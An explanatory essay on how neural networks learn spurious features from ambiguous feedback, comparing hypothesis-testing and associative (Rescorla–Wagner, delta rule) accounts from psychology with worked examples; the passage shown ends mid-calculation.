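# How neural networks learn spurious features from ambiguous feedback: hypothesis testing or gradual association

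## When the training signal fits more than one rule

Neural networks learn from labels, rewards or stated preferences that mark some answers as better than others. This feedback often fits several rules equally well, or nearly so. The network may then rely on a property of the input that correlated with the right answer during training but has nothing to do with the task. Machine-learning researchers call such a property a spurious feature, and reliance on it shortcut learning. A network that has learned a shortcut scores well on examples like those it trained on but fails when the correlation no longer holds. Researchers disagree about how networks learn shortcuts. Psychologists who studied animals and people developed two accounts of learning from ambiguous evidence, and either might describe a neural network. The learner either tries out whole rules or gradually adjusts the weight it gives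 to every cue.

Suppose a developer wants to train a classifier (a program that sorts inputs into classes) to tell computer code from prose. All the code in her collection happens to be in Spanish, and all the prose is in English. She labels the code X and the prose Y, and trains the classifier until it makes no mistakes. It may have learned to detect code, or it may just as well have learned to detect Spanish, as language models fine-tuned on such a collection tend to do. Her labels are all correct, but they fit both rules, so adding more passages of the same kind would not distinguish between them.

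| | Spanish | English |
|---|---|---|
| **Code** | in the training data, label X | missing |
| **Prose** | missing | in the training data, label Y |

The *core feature*, the property the trainer intends the network to use, is here whether the text is code or prose. Language is the *spurious feature*, which correlates with the correct answer in training but is irrelevant to the intended task. Her labels are *ambiguous feedback* because they are fully or mostly consistent with more than one rule. To find out what the classifier learned, she has to test it on the two missing combinations, Spanish prose and English code. This is a *conflict test*, a test on inputs where the core and spurious features imply different answers. If the classifier labels Spanish prose X and English code Y, it is using language.

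Four rules over these two properties reproduce her labels without error: X for code, X for Spanish, X for either, and X only for both. Each rule labels the missing cells differently, so a conflict test on only one cell can mislead. Networks also give graded outputs, and the test has a graded version. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) joins the spurious part of one example to the core part of an unrelated example, feeds the hybrid to the trained model, and computes the covariance between the model's output and the first example's label. A model that ignores the spurious feature has a covariance of zero. The higher the covariance, the worse the model performs on data where the two features vary independently.

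Code is the core feature only because the trainer wants a code detector. A trainer who wanted a language detector could use the same passages with the same labels, and then language would be the core feature and code the spurious one. Some definitions try to avoid this dependence on the trainer. *DDB* (2025) defines core features as those that causally determine the correct label, and spurious features as those that correlate with it through peculiarities of the dataset. This works where everyone agrees on what the correct label is, but that agreement amounts to fixing the intention in advance.

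*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) is the standard statement of the problem. It brought together failures that researchers had mostly discussed under separate names. In one, a classifier trained to detect pneumonia in X-ray scans from several hospitals did surprisingly badly on scans from new hospitals. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for instance from a metal token on the scan, and based its predictions largely on that hospital's rate of pneumonia. Geirhos and colleagues sorted decision rules by how widely they work. Some fit only the training examples. Others also fit new examples from the same source, but only some of those still work when the source changes. A shortcut works on new examples from the same source, which was the usual test in machine learning, but fails when the source changes. They wrote that it is "in the eye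 of the beholder" which rule counts as the intended one.

"Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks" also notes that the problem predates neural networks. Rats in one maze experiment seemed to distinguish subtle shades of colour, despite their poor colour vision. They were smelling the paint, and once the experimenters controlled for odour, they could no longer tell the shades apart.

### Three kinds of ambiguity

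The Spanish-code collection is an extreme case because its two features always agree. Geirhos and colleagues built a toy version with pictures of stars and moons. During training, the stars appeared only at the top right or bottom left, and the moons only at the top left or bottom right. Shape, location and the number of white pixels (the moons were smaller) would each have solved the task. A three-layer, fully connected network learned location, and its accuracy fell to chance once the shapes moved elsewhere. Nothing in the training set favoured shape, so the reason the network learned location lay in its architecture, starting weights or training procedure. A convolutional network, which looks for the same patterns at every position, could not have relied on location.

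More often, the features agree on most examples but not all. CelebA is a collection of celebrity photographs that researchers use to train classifiers for blond hair. Hair colour is the core feature, but most of the blond people in the collection are women with long hair, so gender and hair length also predict the label. The examples in which the spurious feature predicts the correct label form the majority group, and those in which it predicts the wrong one form the minority group. *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (2025) treats as canonical the case in which the core feature predicts every training label and the spurious feature predicts all but a fraction of them. The training data then contain evidence against relying on the spurious feature, but there may be very little of it. If the minority group makes up 5% of the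 examples, a classifier that uses only the spurious feature is still right 95% of the time.

Theorists have since worked out some conditions under which that evidence comes too late or has too little effect. According to *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026), a network fits the spurious feature first when that feature is frequent in the data and stronger than the core feature, though the proof covers only a simplified, nearly linear regime of training. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) proves a stronger result for a small nonlinear network, in a setting where the core feature depends on two input bits and the spurious feature on only one. If the minority share shrinks fast enough as the inputs grow longer, accuracy tends to 100% on the majority group and to zero on the minority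 group, even with about as much data as the network would need to learn the core feature if the spurious one were absent. When the minority share stays constant, the paper's preliminary evidence suggests that the network eventually learns the core feature but also keeps the spurious one.

The third possibility is that the *feedback itself is noisy*. *On the Role of Label Noise in the Feature Learning Process* (2025) distinguishes an example's true label from the label the learner observes, which is flipped with some probability below one half so that the signal remains learnable. Even the intended rule then disagrees with some training labels. The core feature loses the perfect record that was the only sure way to distinguish it in the hair-colour case, and a mismatch between answer and feedback may now mean a bad rule or a bad label. A network with enough weights can fit such a training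 set by using either feature and memorising the exceptions. In the linear model that *Understanding Domain Generalization* (2024) analyses, gradient descent (the usual training procedure) favours whichever solution needs smaller weights, and more label noise skews the classifier further towards the spurious feature. In the paper's experiments, adding label noise raised the minority group's error much more than the majority's, though more data reduced all the errors.

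Real feedback tends to mix these. For example, a human rater who compares two answers makes mistakes and also tends to like features that usually, but not always, accompany quality.

### Small steps in the weights, and the question they leave open

A neural network is a function with a large number of adjustable parameters, its weights. Training starts from random weights. The network receives a batch of examples and produces answers, and a formula called the loss turns the mismatch between answers and feedback into a single number. Calculus then gives, for every weight at once, the rate at which the loss would change if that weight moved slightly. These rates together are the gradient, and gradient descent moves each weight a short distance in the direction that lowers the loss:

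$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \eta\,\nabla L(w_t)$$

Here $w_t$ stands for all the weights after $t$ steps, $\nabla L$ for the gradient of the loss, and $\eta$ for the learning rate, a small positive number. LaBonte and Muthukumar used a learning rate of 0.05 and batches of 5,000 examples in one simulation. The procedure repeats with a new batch, typically many thousands of times. It never lists candidate rules or compares them.

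In the *hypothesis account*, a learner holds one whole rule at a time, uses it to answer while the feedback fits, and replaces it when the feedback contradicts it. In the *associative account*, a learner adjusts the strength of every cue present by a small step on each trial. Its answer depends on the cues' combined strengths, so it can rely on two cues at once, and on one more than the other.

Psychologists still test these accounts against each other. In one well-studied case, a person hears an unknown word several times, each time with a different set of objects in view. In their review *What have we learned from 15 years of research* (2023), Roembke, Simonetti and colleagues describe two explanations of how the person learns the word. In one, the person strengthens the link between the word and everything in view. In the other, the person guesses one meaning, keeps it while it holds up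 and otherwise guesses again. They conclude that a mixture fits the data best, with gradual association at the core and explicit guesses influencing which associations form. Participants in those experiments got no feedback on their choices. *Humans combine value learning and hypothesis testing strategically* studies people who get unreliable feedback, and fits an incremental model, a rule-testing model and a hybrid to their choices trial by trial.

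Gradient descent changes a neural network's weights in small steps whatever the network learns, so the small steps are not evidence for the associative account. The open question is how the network's behaviour (the answers it gives) and its internal features (what its activations encode about the input) change during training. Either could in principle change in the way the hypothesis account describes, even while every weight moves smoothly.

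A network's behaviour can change suddenly even when its weights change gradually. Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022), in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, trained networks on a task whose answer depends on a few bits hidden in a longer string. In most of their set-ups, the error stayed flat for a long time and then dropped steeply. The weights had been moving towards the solution all along, but neither the error nor the loss showed this. Löwe, Touzo and colleagues (2024), in *Abrupt and spontaneous strategy switches emerge in simple regularised neural networks*, observed sudden changes of strategy in a network with only two inputs and one output, trained throughout by the same gradual rule.

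A jump in accuracy does not establish that a network dropped one hypothesis for another. Nor is a smooth curve good evidence for the associative account, because accuracy averaged over many networks rises smoothly even if each one jumps at a different time. Testing networks during training on inputs where the features conflict gives better evidence. On the strict hypothesis account, a network's answers should follow one feature at a time, and it should learn nothing about the other feature in the meantime. On the associative account, both features should gain strength from early on, and the network should be less confident in its answer when they conflict. Researchers can check the same thing for features that do not yet affect the answers by using a *probe*, a small classifier trained on a network's internal activations to see what they encode.

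### A two-feature environment

A small example can be calculated by hand. Let the feedback $y$ be $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability. The learner sees two features, each also $+1$ or $-1$. The core feature $c$ agrees with the feedback on 90% of trials and the spurious feature $s$ on 80%. Given the feedback, the two features are independent, so knowing whether one matches it doesn't help predict whether the other does. Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021), in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, used environments of this form as a simplified model of a popular image task in which the colour of a handwritten digit correlates with its class.

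| Core feature | Spurious feature | Share of trials |
|---|---|---|
| matches the feedback | matches the feedback | 72% |
| matches | does not match | 18% |
| does not match | matches | 8% |
| does not match | does not match | 2% |

In this environment, the two features agree on 74% of trials and conflict on the other 26%. If the core feature is the answer the trainer intends, the feedback is wrong on 10% of trials.

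A learner that always answers by the core feature is right on 90% of trials, and one that always answers by the spurious feature on 80%. No rule that uses both can beat 90%, because even on the conflict trials the core feature is the better bet (it matches the feedback on 18 of every 26). For a learner that outputs probabilities, though, the spurious feature is still worth something. By Bayes' rule the log-odds that $y = +1$ are

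$$\ln\frac{P(y=+1 \mid c,s)}{P(y=-1 \mid c,s)} = c\,\ln 9 + s\,\ln 4 \approx 2.20\,c + 1.39\,s$$

A learner that uses both features should be 97% confident when they agree and 69% confident in the core feature's answer when they conflict. A learner that uses only the core feature should be 90% confident on every trial. Under logarithmic loss, the standard for classifiers, the core-only learner has an average loss of 0.325 per trial and the learner that uses both has 0.252. Training that minimises this loss will therefore put weight on the spurious feature, even though doing so corrects no answers. The two learners are equally accurate, but their confidence on the conflict trials distinguishes them.

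Kamath and colleagues found the same pattern in a close variant, which pools this environment with another whose spurious feature agrees with the feedback on 75% of trials. A predictor fitted to minimise squared error on the pooled data gave an output of about 0.94 when both features were $+1$ and about 0.45 when only the core feature was. A predictor that used only the core feature gave 0.8 in both cases. The two predictors gave the same yes-or-no answers. When the spurious correlation reversed, so that the feature agreed with the feedback on only 10% of trials, those answers stayed the same, but the fitted predictor's loss rose to 0.28 while the core-only predictor's stayed at 0.18.

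The answers survive the reversal only when the core feature is the stronger of the two. In another of their examples, the core feature agrees with the feedback on only 75% of trials, while the spurious feature agrees on 90% in one training environment and 80% in the other. The fitted predictor's answers then follow the spurious feature entirely, and after the same reversal nine in ten of them are wrong.

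## Learning as testing one hypothesis at a time

In the early 1930s the psychologist I. Krechevsky re-examined how rats learn to tell two signals apart. In such experiments, a rat's score tends to stay near chance for a while before it rises. Krechevsky rejected the usual view among psychologists that the rat behaves randomly during this *presolution period*. Tufts University's *On the Pre-Solution Period in Learning* quotes him describing the rat as "attempting various solutions and giving them up when they fail". Karl Lashley had suggested this earlier, after training several hundred rats. Before they responded to the light that marked the right choice, they usually responded to position, to alternation or to the experimenter's movements. Lashley thought the association with the light then formed very quickly, but he had no objective way of recording the earlier habits.

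Krechevsky (1933), in *The Docile Nature of "Hypotheses"*, used "hypothesis" for any systematic way an animal responds before it solves the problem. A rat that always turns left has a hypothesis in this sense, regardless of what it is thinking. In another experiment, Krechevsky (1933) arranged the apparatus so that a rat could adopt any of eight hypotheses, and compared strains bred for good and poor maze learning. Kenneth Spence objected in 1940 that such habits did not help the animal and would, if anything, delay learning.

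*Some Hypothesis Theory Models for Performance in Concept Learning Tasks* (Kenoyer, 1970) describes Marvin Levine's method for identifying the hypotheses that people hold. Levine gave people problems with eight possible simple rules and included runs of four trials without feedback, called *blank trials*. He chose the stimuli on these trials so that each rule produced a different pattern of four answers. Only eight of the sixteen possible patterns match a rule, so someone answering at random would match one half the time. In one experiment, the correct rule depended on colour for the first twelve problems and on letter for the next twelve. Colour hypotheses became more common over the first twelve problems and dropped suddenly once the solution changed, while letter hypotheses rose to about half of the total.

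Kenoyer and a colleague later told people "right" on each of their first three trials, whatever they answered, and then treated the one rule that fitted those answers as correct. Someone who guessed until their first error would have a 1 in 64 chance of getting all six remaining trials right. The participants got 97.6% of their answers right, so nearly all of them must have been using a rule, or narrowing down to one, from the start.

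### The all-or-none model

In the 1960s Frank Restle, and then Gordon Bower and Tom Trabasso, turned this idea into mathematics. In their experiments a person sorts cards that vary in several two-valued dimensions, such as colour and shape, and one dimension determines the right answer. The model has three steps:

1. The learner holds one rule and answers by it.
2. After a correct answer, the learner keeps the rule.
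3. After an error, the learner draws a new rule at random from the whole pool, which still includes the rule that just failed.

Some cues are easier to notice than others, so each cue $j$ has a weight $w_j$. The chance of drawing it is its share of the total, $c_j = w_j / \sum_i w_i$. Let $c$ be the chance of drawing the correct rule. Since the pool never changes, $c$ is the same after the first error as after the fiftieth. To make exactly $k$ errors, a learner who starts with a wrong rule must draw another wrong one $k-1$ times and then the right one:

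$$P(T = k) = (1-c)^{k-1}c, \qquad E[T] = \frac{1}{c}$$

This is the geometric distribution. With $c = 0.1$, learners make ten errors on average, but one in ten makes only a single error.

The model also predicts that accuracy does not improve before the last error. A learner who will make another error has not yet found the right rule, and a rule based on an irrelevant dimension is right on half the trials. The learner therefore stays in the same unlearned state until the last error, and accuracy up to then should stay flat at about one half. Averaging over a group of people hides this flat stretch, just as averaging over networks hides jumps in individual networks.

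However, the flat line should lie slightly above chance if people can learn only from errors. Let $p$ be the chance of a correct answer before learning, and $c$ the chance of learning after an error. On each trial in the unlearned state, the learner answers correctly and stays in that state with probability $p$, or answers incorrectly and stays in it with probability $(1-p)(1-c)$. The share of correct answers before the last error is therefore $p/[p+(1-p)(1-c)]$, which is 52.6% for $p = 0.5$ and $c = 0.1$.

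Trabasso and Bower (1966), in *Presolution Dimensional Shifts in Concept Identification*, tested the model on 220 students. Before their last error, the students who had a fixed rule to find were right on 52.4% of trials, with no significant upward trend, and being right on one trial did not predict being right on the next. They noted that 52.4% was significantly above one half, but given the calculation above, this small excess is no sign of partial learning.

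*A Fundamental Property of All-or-None Models* (Suppes and Ginsberg, 1963) found a similar result in children. It used a version of the all-or-none model in which learning can happen on any trial, so accuracy before the last error should stay exactly at $p$. The experiment asked 48 first-grade children whether two small sets were identical. Their accuracy before the last error was flat at about 80%, far above the 50% expected from guessing between two buttons. Following a wrong rule that usually agrees with the right one, or relying on a spurious feature, would produce such a plateau. However, when Suppes and Ginsberg rescaled each learner's trials to a common length before averaging, some of the curves in their wider set of experiments departed significantly from a flat line. *Concept formation by kindergarten children in a card sorting task* likewise reports that Suppes's data mostly fitted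 the all-or-none model but usually showed some improvement shortly before the children reached the learning criterion.

In all-or-none learning, a learner can acquire the parts of a solution at different times. In *Component Learning in the Four-Category Concept Problem*, Trabasso and Bower (1964) gave students a task in which colour and form together determined one of four categories. They treated the task as two separate problems and predicted students' accuracy by multiplying the accuracies of two other groups, each of which had to learn only one half. This predicted an average of 18.4 errors per student, and the actual average was 18.7. How quickly a student learned the colour half had almost no correlation with how quickly they learned the form half. Multiplying the accuracies would work for gradual learning too, but the results show how a learner could come to use two features by acquiring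 them at separate moments.

The assumption that learners forget every rejected rule held up less well. In the 1966 experiment, Trabasso and Bower began with one of two dimensions correct. On every second error, they said "correct" and silently switched to the other dimension, matching its values to the answers so that the student's response was right. For a learner without memory, this should be as easy as a problem in which both dimensions are correct throughout, because picking either one ends the errors. Students learned much more slowly, at a rate of 0.135 per error against 0.239.

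Trabasso and Bower concluded that people remember the previous card, set aside any dimension that the two cards contradict, and return it to the pool after some further errors. Simulations matched the data best when the dimension was set aside for three or four errors. The revised rule also fits their earlier finding that reversing the answers before a person solved the problem did not slow learning. Kenoyer found further evidence of memory, and evidence that people consider several hypotheses at once. By the end of the 1960s, such findings had cast doubt on the strictest form of the hypothesis account, with one rule and no memory, as a description of people. That form is still useful as a clear case to compare with a network.

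### What happens when a spurious rule is in the pool

Suppose first that the core and spurious features always agree, as in the collection of Spanish code and English prose. A learner who draws "X for Spanish" never makes another error and so never draws again. The same is true of a learner who draws "X for code". If these are the only two rules in the pool that fit, the chance of ending with the spurious one is

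$$\frac{w_s}{w_s + w_c}$$

where $w_s$ and $w_c$ are the weights of the spurious and core features. If language is three times as noticeable as code, three quarters of learners become language detectors, and no amount of further training on the same kind of passage changes this. Each learner relies completely on one feature, and different learners may rely on different ones.

People solve such problems about as fast as the model predicts. When either of two dimensions is enough to solve the problem, the predicted learning rate is the sum of the rates for each dimension alone. Trabasso and Bower measured separate rates of 0.095 and 0.164, which predict a combined rate of 0.259, and they observed 0.239. They also predicted that 13.2 of the 36 students who solved the switching problem would settle on shape, and 13 did. But this second match is weak evidence, because their table of learning rates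 and their later calculation are inconsistent about which dimension was easier.

When the features agree on most examples and the core feature is always right, the hypothesis account predicts that the learner will eventually settle on the core rule for good. A spurious rule that fails on 5% of examples lasts 20 trials on average before its first counterexample. If the learner picks either rule with equal chance after each error, it returns to the spurious rule half the time. A learner that starts with the spurious rule therefore holds it twice on average, for a total of 40 trials. Rarer counterexamples lengthen this period but don't change the outcome. Networks do not seem to behave like this. In LaBonte and Muthukumar's preliminary evidence, the network kept the spurious feature even after it had learned the core one.

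With noisy feedback no rule is safe. In the earlier two-feature environment, where the core feature matches the feedback on 90% of trials and the spurious one on 80%, a learner who switches after every error will hold the core rule for an average of $1/0.1 = 10$ trials and the spurious rule for $1/0.2 = 5$. If it draws each rule equally often, the share of time it spends on the core rule is

$$\frac{10}{10 + 5} = \frac{2}{3}$$

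and it never settles. Its accuracy is 86.7%, against 90% for a learner who stays with the core rule. If the spurious feature is twice as likely to be drawn, the learner spends only half its time on the core rule.

On conflict trials, this learner follows the core feature 67% of the time. A learner that combines both features by Bayes' rule is 69% confident in the core feature's answer on the same trials. If the Bayesian learner chose answers in proportion to its confidence, the two learners' averages would be almost impossible to tell apart. Their sequences of answers would differ, though, because the hypothesis tester follows one feature for a run of trials before switching to the other, whereas the Bayesian learner's choices on successive conflict trials would be independent.

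Memory can make noisy feedback more damaging. Trabasso and Bower cite two experiments in which people received random feedback before starting a problem with consistent feedback. The random feedback slowed their later learning, and 4 trials of it slowed them as much as 60 did. The revised model explains this by assuming that one misleading trial was enough to make people set the correct dimension aside for a while.

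### Rules that survive a few failures

A more sensible learner would tolerate some errors before giving up a rule. *Humans combine value learning and hypothesis testing strategically* describes such a model, *value-based serial hypothesis testing*, and compares it with others on a learning task. On each trial, 102 participants designed an icon by choosing its colour, shape and texture, or left some of these to the computer. In each game, one, two or all three of these dimensions mattered, and each dimension that mattered had one rewarding feature. The chance of a reward rose from 20% for an icon with no rewarding features to 80% for an icon with all of them. Participants had 30 trials to work out the rule in each game, and in half of the games they knew in advance how many dimensions mattered.

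The model's learner tests one hypothesis and keeps count of its rewards. After $n$ trials with $r$ rewards it estimates the hypothesis's success rate as $\hat P = (r+1)/(n+2)$, and it keeps the hypothesis with probability

$$P(\text{stay}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta(\hat P - \theta)}}$$

where $\theta$ is a threshold and $\beta$ sets how sharply the learner reacts to it. Meanwhile, the learner also keeps a running value for each feature and adjusts it a little after every reward or failure. When it abandons a hypothesis, it tends to pick a new one whose features have high values. The older models drew the new rule without regard to any such record.

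In the 90%/80% environment, a tolerant learner that settles on the spurious rule may keep it for dozens of trials. A new rule that has succeeded once has an estimated success rate of only 2/3, so the threshold must be fairly low for any rule to be tested properly. With $\theta = 0.6$ and $\beta = 20$, for example, the learner abandons the core rule about once in 400 trials and the spurious one about once in 56, once the rule has a long record. In the long run, the learner still strongly favors the core rule.

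The researchers fitted each model to a participant's choices in all games but one, then measured how much probability it gave to the choices in the remaining game. Each trial had 64 possible choices, so guessing would score about 0.016.

| Model | How it learns | Average likelihood per trial |
|---|---|---|
| Bayesian rule learning | updates the probability of every possible rule | 0.045 |
| Feature values only | adjusts a value for each feature | 0.118 |
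| Random-switch hypothesis testing | tests one rule, replaces it without using feature values | 0.160 |
| Value-based hypothesis testing | tests one rule, uses feature values to choose the next | 0.202 |

The model that combined hypothesis testing with learned feature values did best. When participants knew how many dimensions mattered, hypothesis testing contributed most in the one-dimension games, and feature values contributed more as the number of dimensions rose. The task may favour hypothesis testing, since people who design their own examples can test a guess directly. The combined model also failed to predict accurately how many features participants would choose. Still, neither mechanism alone easily explains these choices. A learner that combines the two keeps some information about features outside its current hypothesis, so evidence that a network has encoded an unused feature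 would count only against the strict version of the account, in which the learner tracks nothing but its current hypothesis.

The rule a learner reaches may also depend on the rule it tries first. In *Why some simple probabilistic rules are difficult to learn*, Chen, Teng and colleagues (2024) asked people to predict a player's next choice from his and his opponent's previous choices. People quickly learned that the player repeated or switched his own choice, even though he followed the rule only 80% of the time. When his next choice depended on whether the two previous choices matched, people's predictions were still near chance after 320 trials. The two previous choices had only four possible combinations, so the number of candidate rules cannot explain the failure.

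In Chen and colleagues' proposed model, the learner gives each hypothesis a weight, and feedback shifts weight between hypotheses that differ by a single operation. The model fitted people's choices better than a reinforcement-learning model that updated each rule's weight separately. With settings estimated from people learning one rule, it could also predict performance on the other rules, which the reinforcement-learning model could not. The learner still considers whole rules, but it chooses by weighing several together instead of holding one at a time.

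### What a hypothesis could be in a network

The most literal neural-network version of testing one hypothesis at a time is random search, which draws all the weights at random, checks whether the network fits the feedback, and draws again if it does not. This is the all-or-none model without memory, with $c$ equal to the share of weight settings that fit. It is too slow for most tasks. If random weights gave each example either label with equal chance, fitting 20 examples would take about a million draws on average, and each further example would double that. The actual number would differ because random networks do not produce all labellings equally often. Unlike random search, gradient descent starts each step from the weights reached in the previous step. Tasks whose answer depends on a few hidden bits allow a direct test of whether it does better than random search.

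The outcome of training could resemble a random draw even if the process does not. *Updating the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, a forum post whose author claims only modest confidence, cites work by Mingard and colleagues for the idea that training in effect picks at random among the solutions that fit the data. The chance of ending with a spurious rule would then depend on how many parameter settings implement it, much as it depends on a cue's weight in the model of people. This would not show whether the network had tried rules one after another.

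A second way to apply hypothesis testing to neural networks is to treat the hypotheses as subnetworks that exist before training starts. On a popular reading of the *lottery ticket hypothesis*, a randomly initialised network already contains a subnetwork that is fairly good at the task, and training strengthens it and weakens the rest. The original experiment showed only that a subnetwork could learn the task on its own, not that it could do the task before training. Researchers trained a network, kept the small fraction of weights that ended up largest, and removed the others. They then reset the remaining weights to their starting values and trained them again. This much smaller network did almost as well as the full one.

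The post's author doubts that a random network contains, say, a neuron that reliably detects dogs. There are far too many possible functions for even a big network to include most of them by chance, although it might contain very simple features such as edge detectors. A commenter points to an experiment in which researchers only chose which random weights to remove, without changing the rest, and the network still reached 65% accuracy on a standard ten-class image task. The author replies that removing connections changes what the remaining neurons compute. With enough spare connections, one could produce almost any circuit this way, so choosing what to remove is itself a form of training. This seems right to me about that experiment, but it leaves open how much useful structure the full network had at the start.

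The post proposes a different set of candidates. In very large networks each weight moves only slightly during training, so a linear approximation around the starting weights $\theta_0$ describes the trained network fairly well:

$$f(x, \theta_0 + \Delta\theta) \approx f(x, \theta_0) + \Delta\theta \cdot \frac{\partial f}{\partial \theta}(x, \theta_0)$$

The starting weights fix the derivatives, and training only determines how much of each to add, so the candidates are all the functions these sums can produce. As someone noted in a reply to the post, this picture cannot explain how networks learn new features, because what each neuron computes doesn't change during training.

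In both versions, the candidates exist before learning begins, but neither version involves testing them one at a time. Gradient descent adjusts every weight at once, and each weight may belong to many subnetworks, some helpful and some not. In the collection of Spanish code and English prose, a subnetwork that responds to Spanish and one that responds to code would both fit every label. Training could strengthen both until the error was gone, and selection among subnetworks does not by itself explain why either would become dominant.

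## Learning as gradual adjustment of every cue

Kenneth Spence, who objected to Krechevsky's "hypotheses", had published a rival theory of discrimination learning in 1936. He agreed that rats behave systematically before they solve a problem. But he thought that calling their habits hypotheses only described the behaviour, and that simple associations could explain it. In his theory, every cue the animal perceives has a strength, its tendency to make the animal approach. After each choice, all the cues at the chosen place gain some strength if the animal is rewarded and lose some if it isn't. Psychologists called this the continuity theory, because learning about the correct cue begins on the first trial and continues through the presolution period.

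Goer (1954), in *Position Preference and Discrimination Learning*, sets out Spence's assumptions in full. Strengths run from 0 to 100. For a cue of strength $s$, the gain $I$ after a reward and the loss $D$ after a failure are

$$I = K e^{-(s-50)^2/(2t^2)}, \qquad D = as - b$$

where $K$, $t$, $a$ and $b$ are constants for each animal. Gains are largest for a cue of middling strength and small near either end of the scale, while losses grow steadily with strength. The strengths of the cues at each place add up, and the animal goes to the place with the larger total.

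In Spence's example, a rat chooses between a left and a right box, one marked with a circle and the other with a triangle. The food is always behind the circle, which changes sides from trial to trial. The rat starts with strong position habits, 90.20 for the left box and 90.00 for the right, and a strength of only 10.00 for each shape. If the circle is on the left on the first trial, the left total is 100.20 and the right total is 100.00, so the rat goes left and finds food. If the triangle is on the left next time, the rat goes left again and finds nothing. The left box's strength is near the top of the scale, so it loses more from this failure than it gained from the reward, and the right box becomes stronger. The rat then goes right until the same thing happens there. To an observer, the rat would seem to have tried "always left", given it up and tried "always right".

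Meanwhile the circle gains strength every time the rat chooses it, and the triangle only loses strength. This doesn't affect the rat's choices while the two boxes differ more in strength than the two shapes do, so the rat is right about half the time. Once the shapes differ more than the boxes, the rat chooses the circle on either side. Accuracy can therefore stay flat and then jump, even though every strength has been changing step by step throughout.

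The psychologist Wolfgang Köhler had taken sudden solutions as evidence that animals learn by more than association. In *Gradual Versus Sudden Solutions to Discrimination Problems*, Spence (1938) conceded that association theorists had never explained sudden solutions satisfactorily and that his own 1936 paper had not considered them, but he maintained that an associative explanation was still possible. The National Academy of Sciences biographical memoir *Kenneth Wartinbee Spence* (2024) counts the explanation he then gave among his main contributions to theory.

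Spence's example shows that a gradual process can produce a sudden solution, but its constants were arbitrary. Goer, who accepted that learning is continuous, found another problem. During the presolution period, the rat's position habit earns food on about half the trials, and habits trained with intermittent reward are very hard to extinguish. Under Clark Hull's wider theory, on which Spence drew, the position habit should therefore have stayed dominant.

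### One error shared by all the cues

In Spence's theory, the amount a cue gains depends only on its own strength. Two cues that always accompany a reward would both rise to the top of the scale, and neither would affect how much the animal learned about the other. Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner (1972), in *A theory of Pavlovian conditioning*, changed this. Their model covers experiments in which a signal such as a tone precedes an outcome such as food or a shock, whatever the animal does. Pearce and Bouton (2001), in *Theories of Associative Learning in Animals*, give its equation for the change in the strength of a cue A on one trial:

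$$\Delta V_A = \alpha\beta(\lambda - V_T)$$

- $V_A$ is the cue's associative strength, or how strongly it predicts the outcome.
- $V_T$ is the sum of the strengths of all the cues present on the trial.
- $\lambda$ is the total strength that the outcome can support. It depends on the size of the outcome, and is zero if there is none.
- $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, depends on how noticeable the cue is.
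- $\beta$, also between 0 and 1, depends on the outcome.

The difference $\lambda - V_T$ is the prediction error. All the cues on a trial share this error, which Pearce and Bouton regard as by far the model's most important feature. If one cue already predicts the outcome, the error is close to zero and a newly added cue gains almost no associative strength. Psychologists call this *blocking*, a form of *cue competition* in which one cue's success in predicting the outcome reduces learning about another.

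Strengths can also become negative. Suppose A has a strength of 1 because shocks follow it, but no shock follows A and B together. The error on the combined trials is then $0 - 1 = -1$, so B's strength drops below zero and B becomes a signal that no shock is coming. Spence's scale stopped at zero, so it could not represent evidence against an outcome.

Engineers arrived at the same formula separately. In the 1960s Bernard Widrow and his colleagues described simple one-layer networks whose weights they adjusted by what became known as the Widrow–Hoff rule. It has several other names, and Milin, Tayyar Madabushi and colleagues (2020) list the delta rule, the least mean square rule and the Rescorla–Wagner rule alongside it. In the notation of neural networks, the *delta rule* is

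$$\Delta w_i = \eta_i\,(y - \hat y)\,x_i, \qquad \hat y = \sum_j w_j x_j$$

Here $x_i$ is the value of feature $i$ on the current example, $w_i$ is its weight, $\hat y$ is the output, $y$ is the feedback and $\eta_i$ is the feature's learning rate. A linear unit is one whose output is this weighted sum. The rule becomes the Rescorla–Wagner equation when $x_i$ is 1 for a present cue and 0 for an absent one, and $w_i$ is replaced with $V_i$, $y$ with $\lambda$ and $\eta_i$ with $\alpha_i\beta$.

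The delta rule is gradient descent for a linear unit. Take half the squared error on one example as the loss:

$$L = \tfrac{1}{2}\Big(y - \sum_j w_j x_j\Big)^2$$

Changing $w_i$ slightly changes the output by $x_i$ times as much, so

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w_i} = -(y - \hat y)\,x_i$$

With a single learning rate $\eta$, the gradient-descent step is $\eta(y - \hat y)x_i$, which is the delta rule. In his notes on the model, Schaeffer also equates the Rescorla–Wagner rule with gradient descent on squared error, performed one trial at a time.

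According to the documentation of pyndl, a software package that implements the rule, the equivalence is exact when all cues share one learning rate and the output is a plain weighted sum. Unequal rates change little, because multiplying each feature's values by $\sqrt{\eta_i}$ and using a rate of 1 for every feature gives the same outputs. A more noticeable cue therefore corresponds to a feature with larger values in a network that uses one learning rate for all its weights. Some simulations use one $\beta$ for trials with the outcome and another for trials without it. This is also gradient descent, but on a squared error that weights one kind of trial more heavily.

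The match has limits as a claim about animals. Dawson, in *Connectionism and Classical Conditioning*, argues that a perceptron, a simple network, and the Rescorla–Wagner model can predict different results for the same conditioning experiment, despite being formally equivalent, because their algorithms differ in detail. Miller, Barnet and Grahame (1995), in *Assessment of the Rescorla-Wagner Model*, found that the model has empirical failures as well as successes. The model is useful here because it makes the associative account precise enough to calculate with. The three cases below code each feature and the feedback as $+1$ or $-1$.

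### Two cues that always agree

In the collection of Spanish code and English prose, the core and spurious features agree on every passage. Let the core feature have a learning rate of 0.1 and the spurious feature, which is easier to notice, a rate of 0.3, with both weights starting at zero. The output for the first passage is zero, so the error is 1 and the weights become 0.1 and 0.3. The next output is 0.4 in the right direction, which leaves an error of 0.6, and the weights rise to 0.16 and 0.48. Each passage removes 40% of the remaining error, so after $n$ passages

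$$w_c = 0.25\,(1 - 0.6^n), \qquad w_s = 0.75\,(1 - 0.6^n)$$

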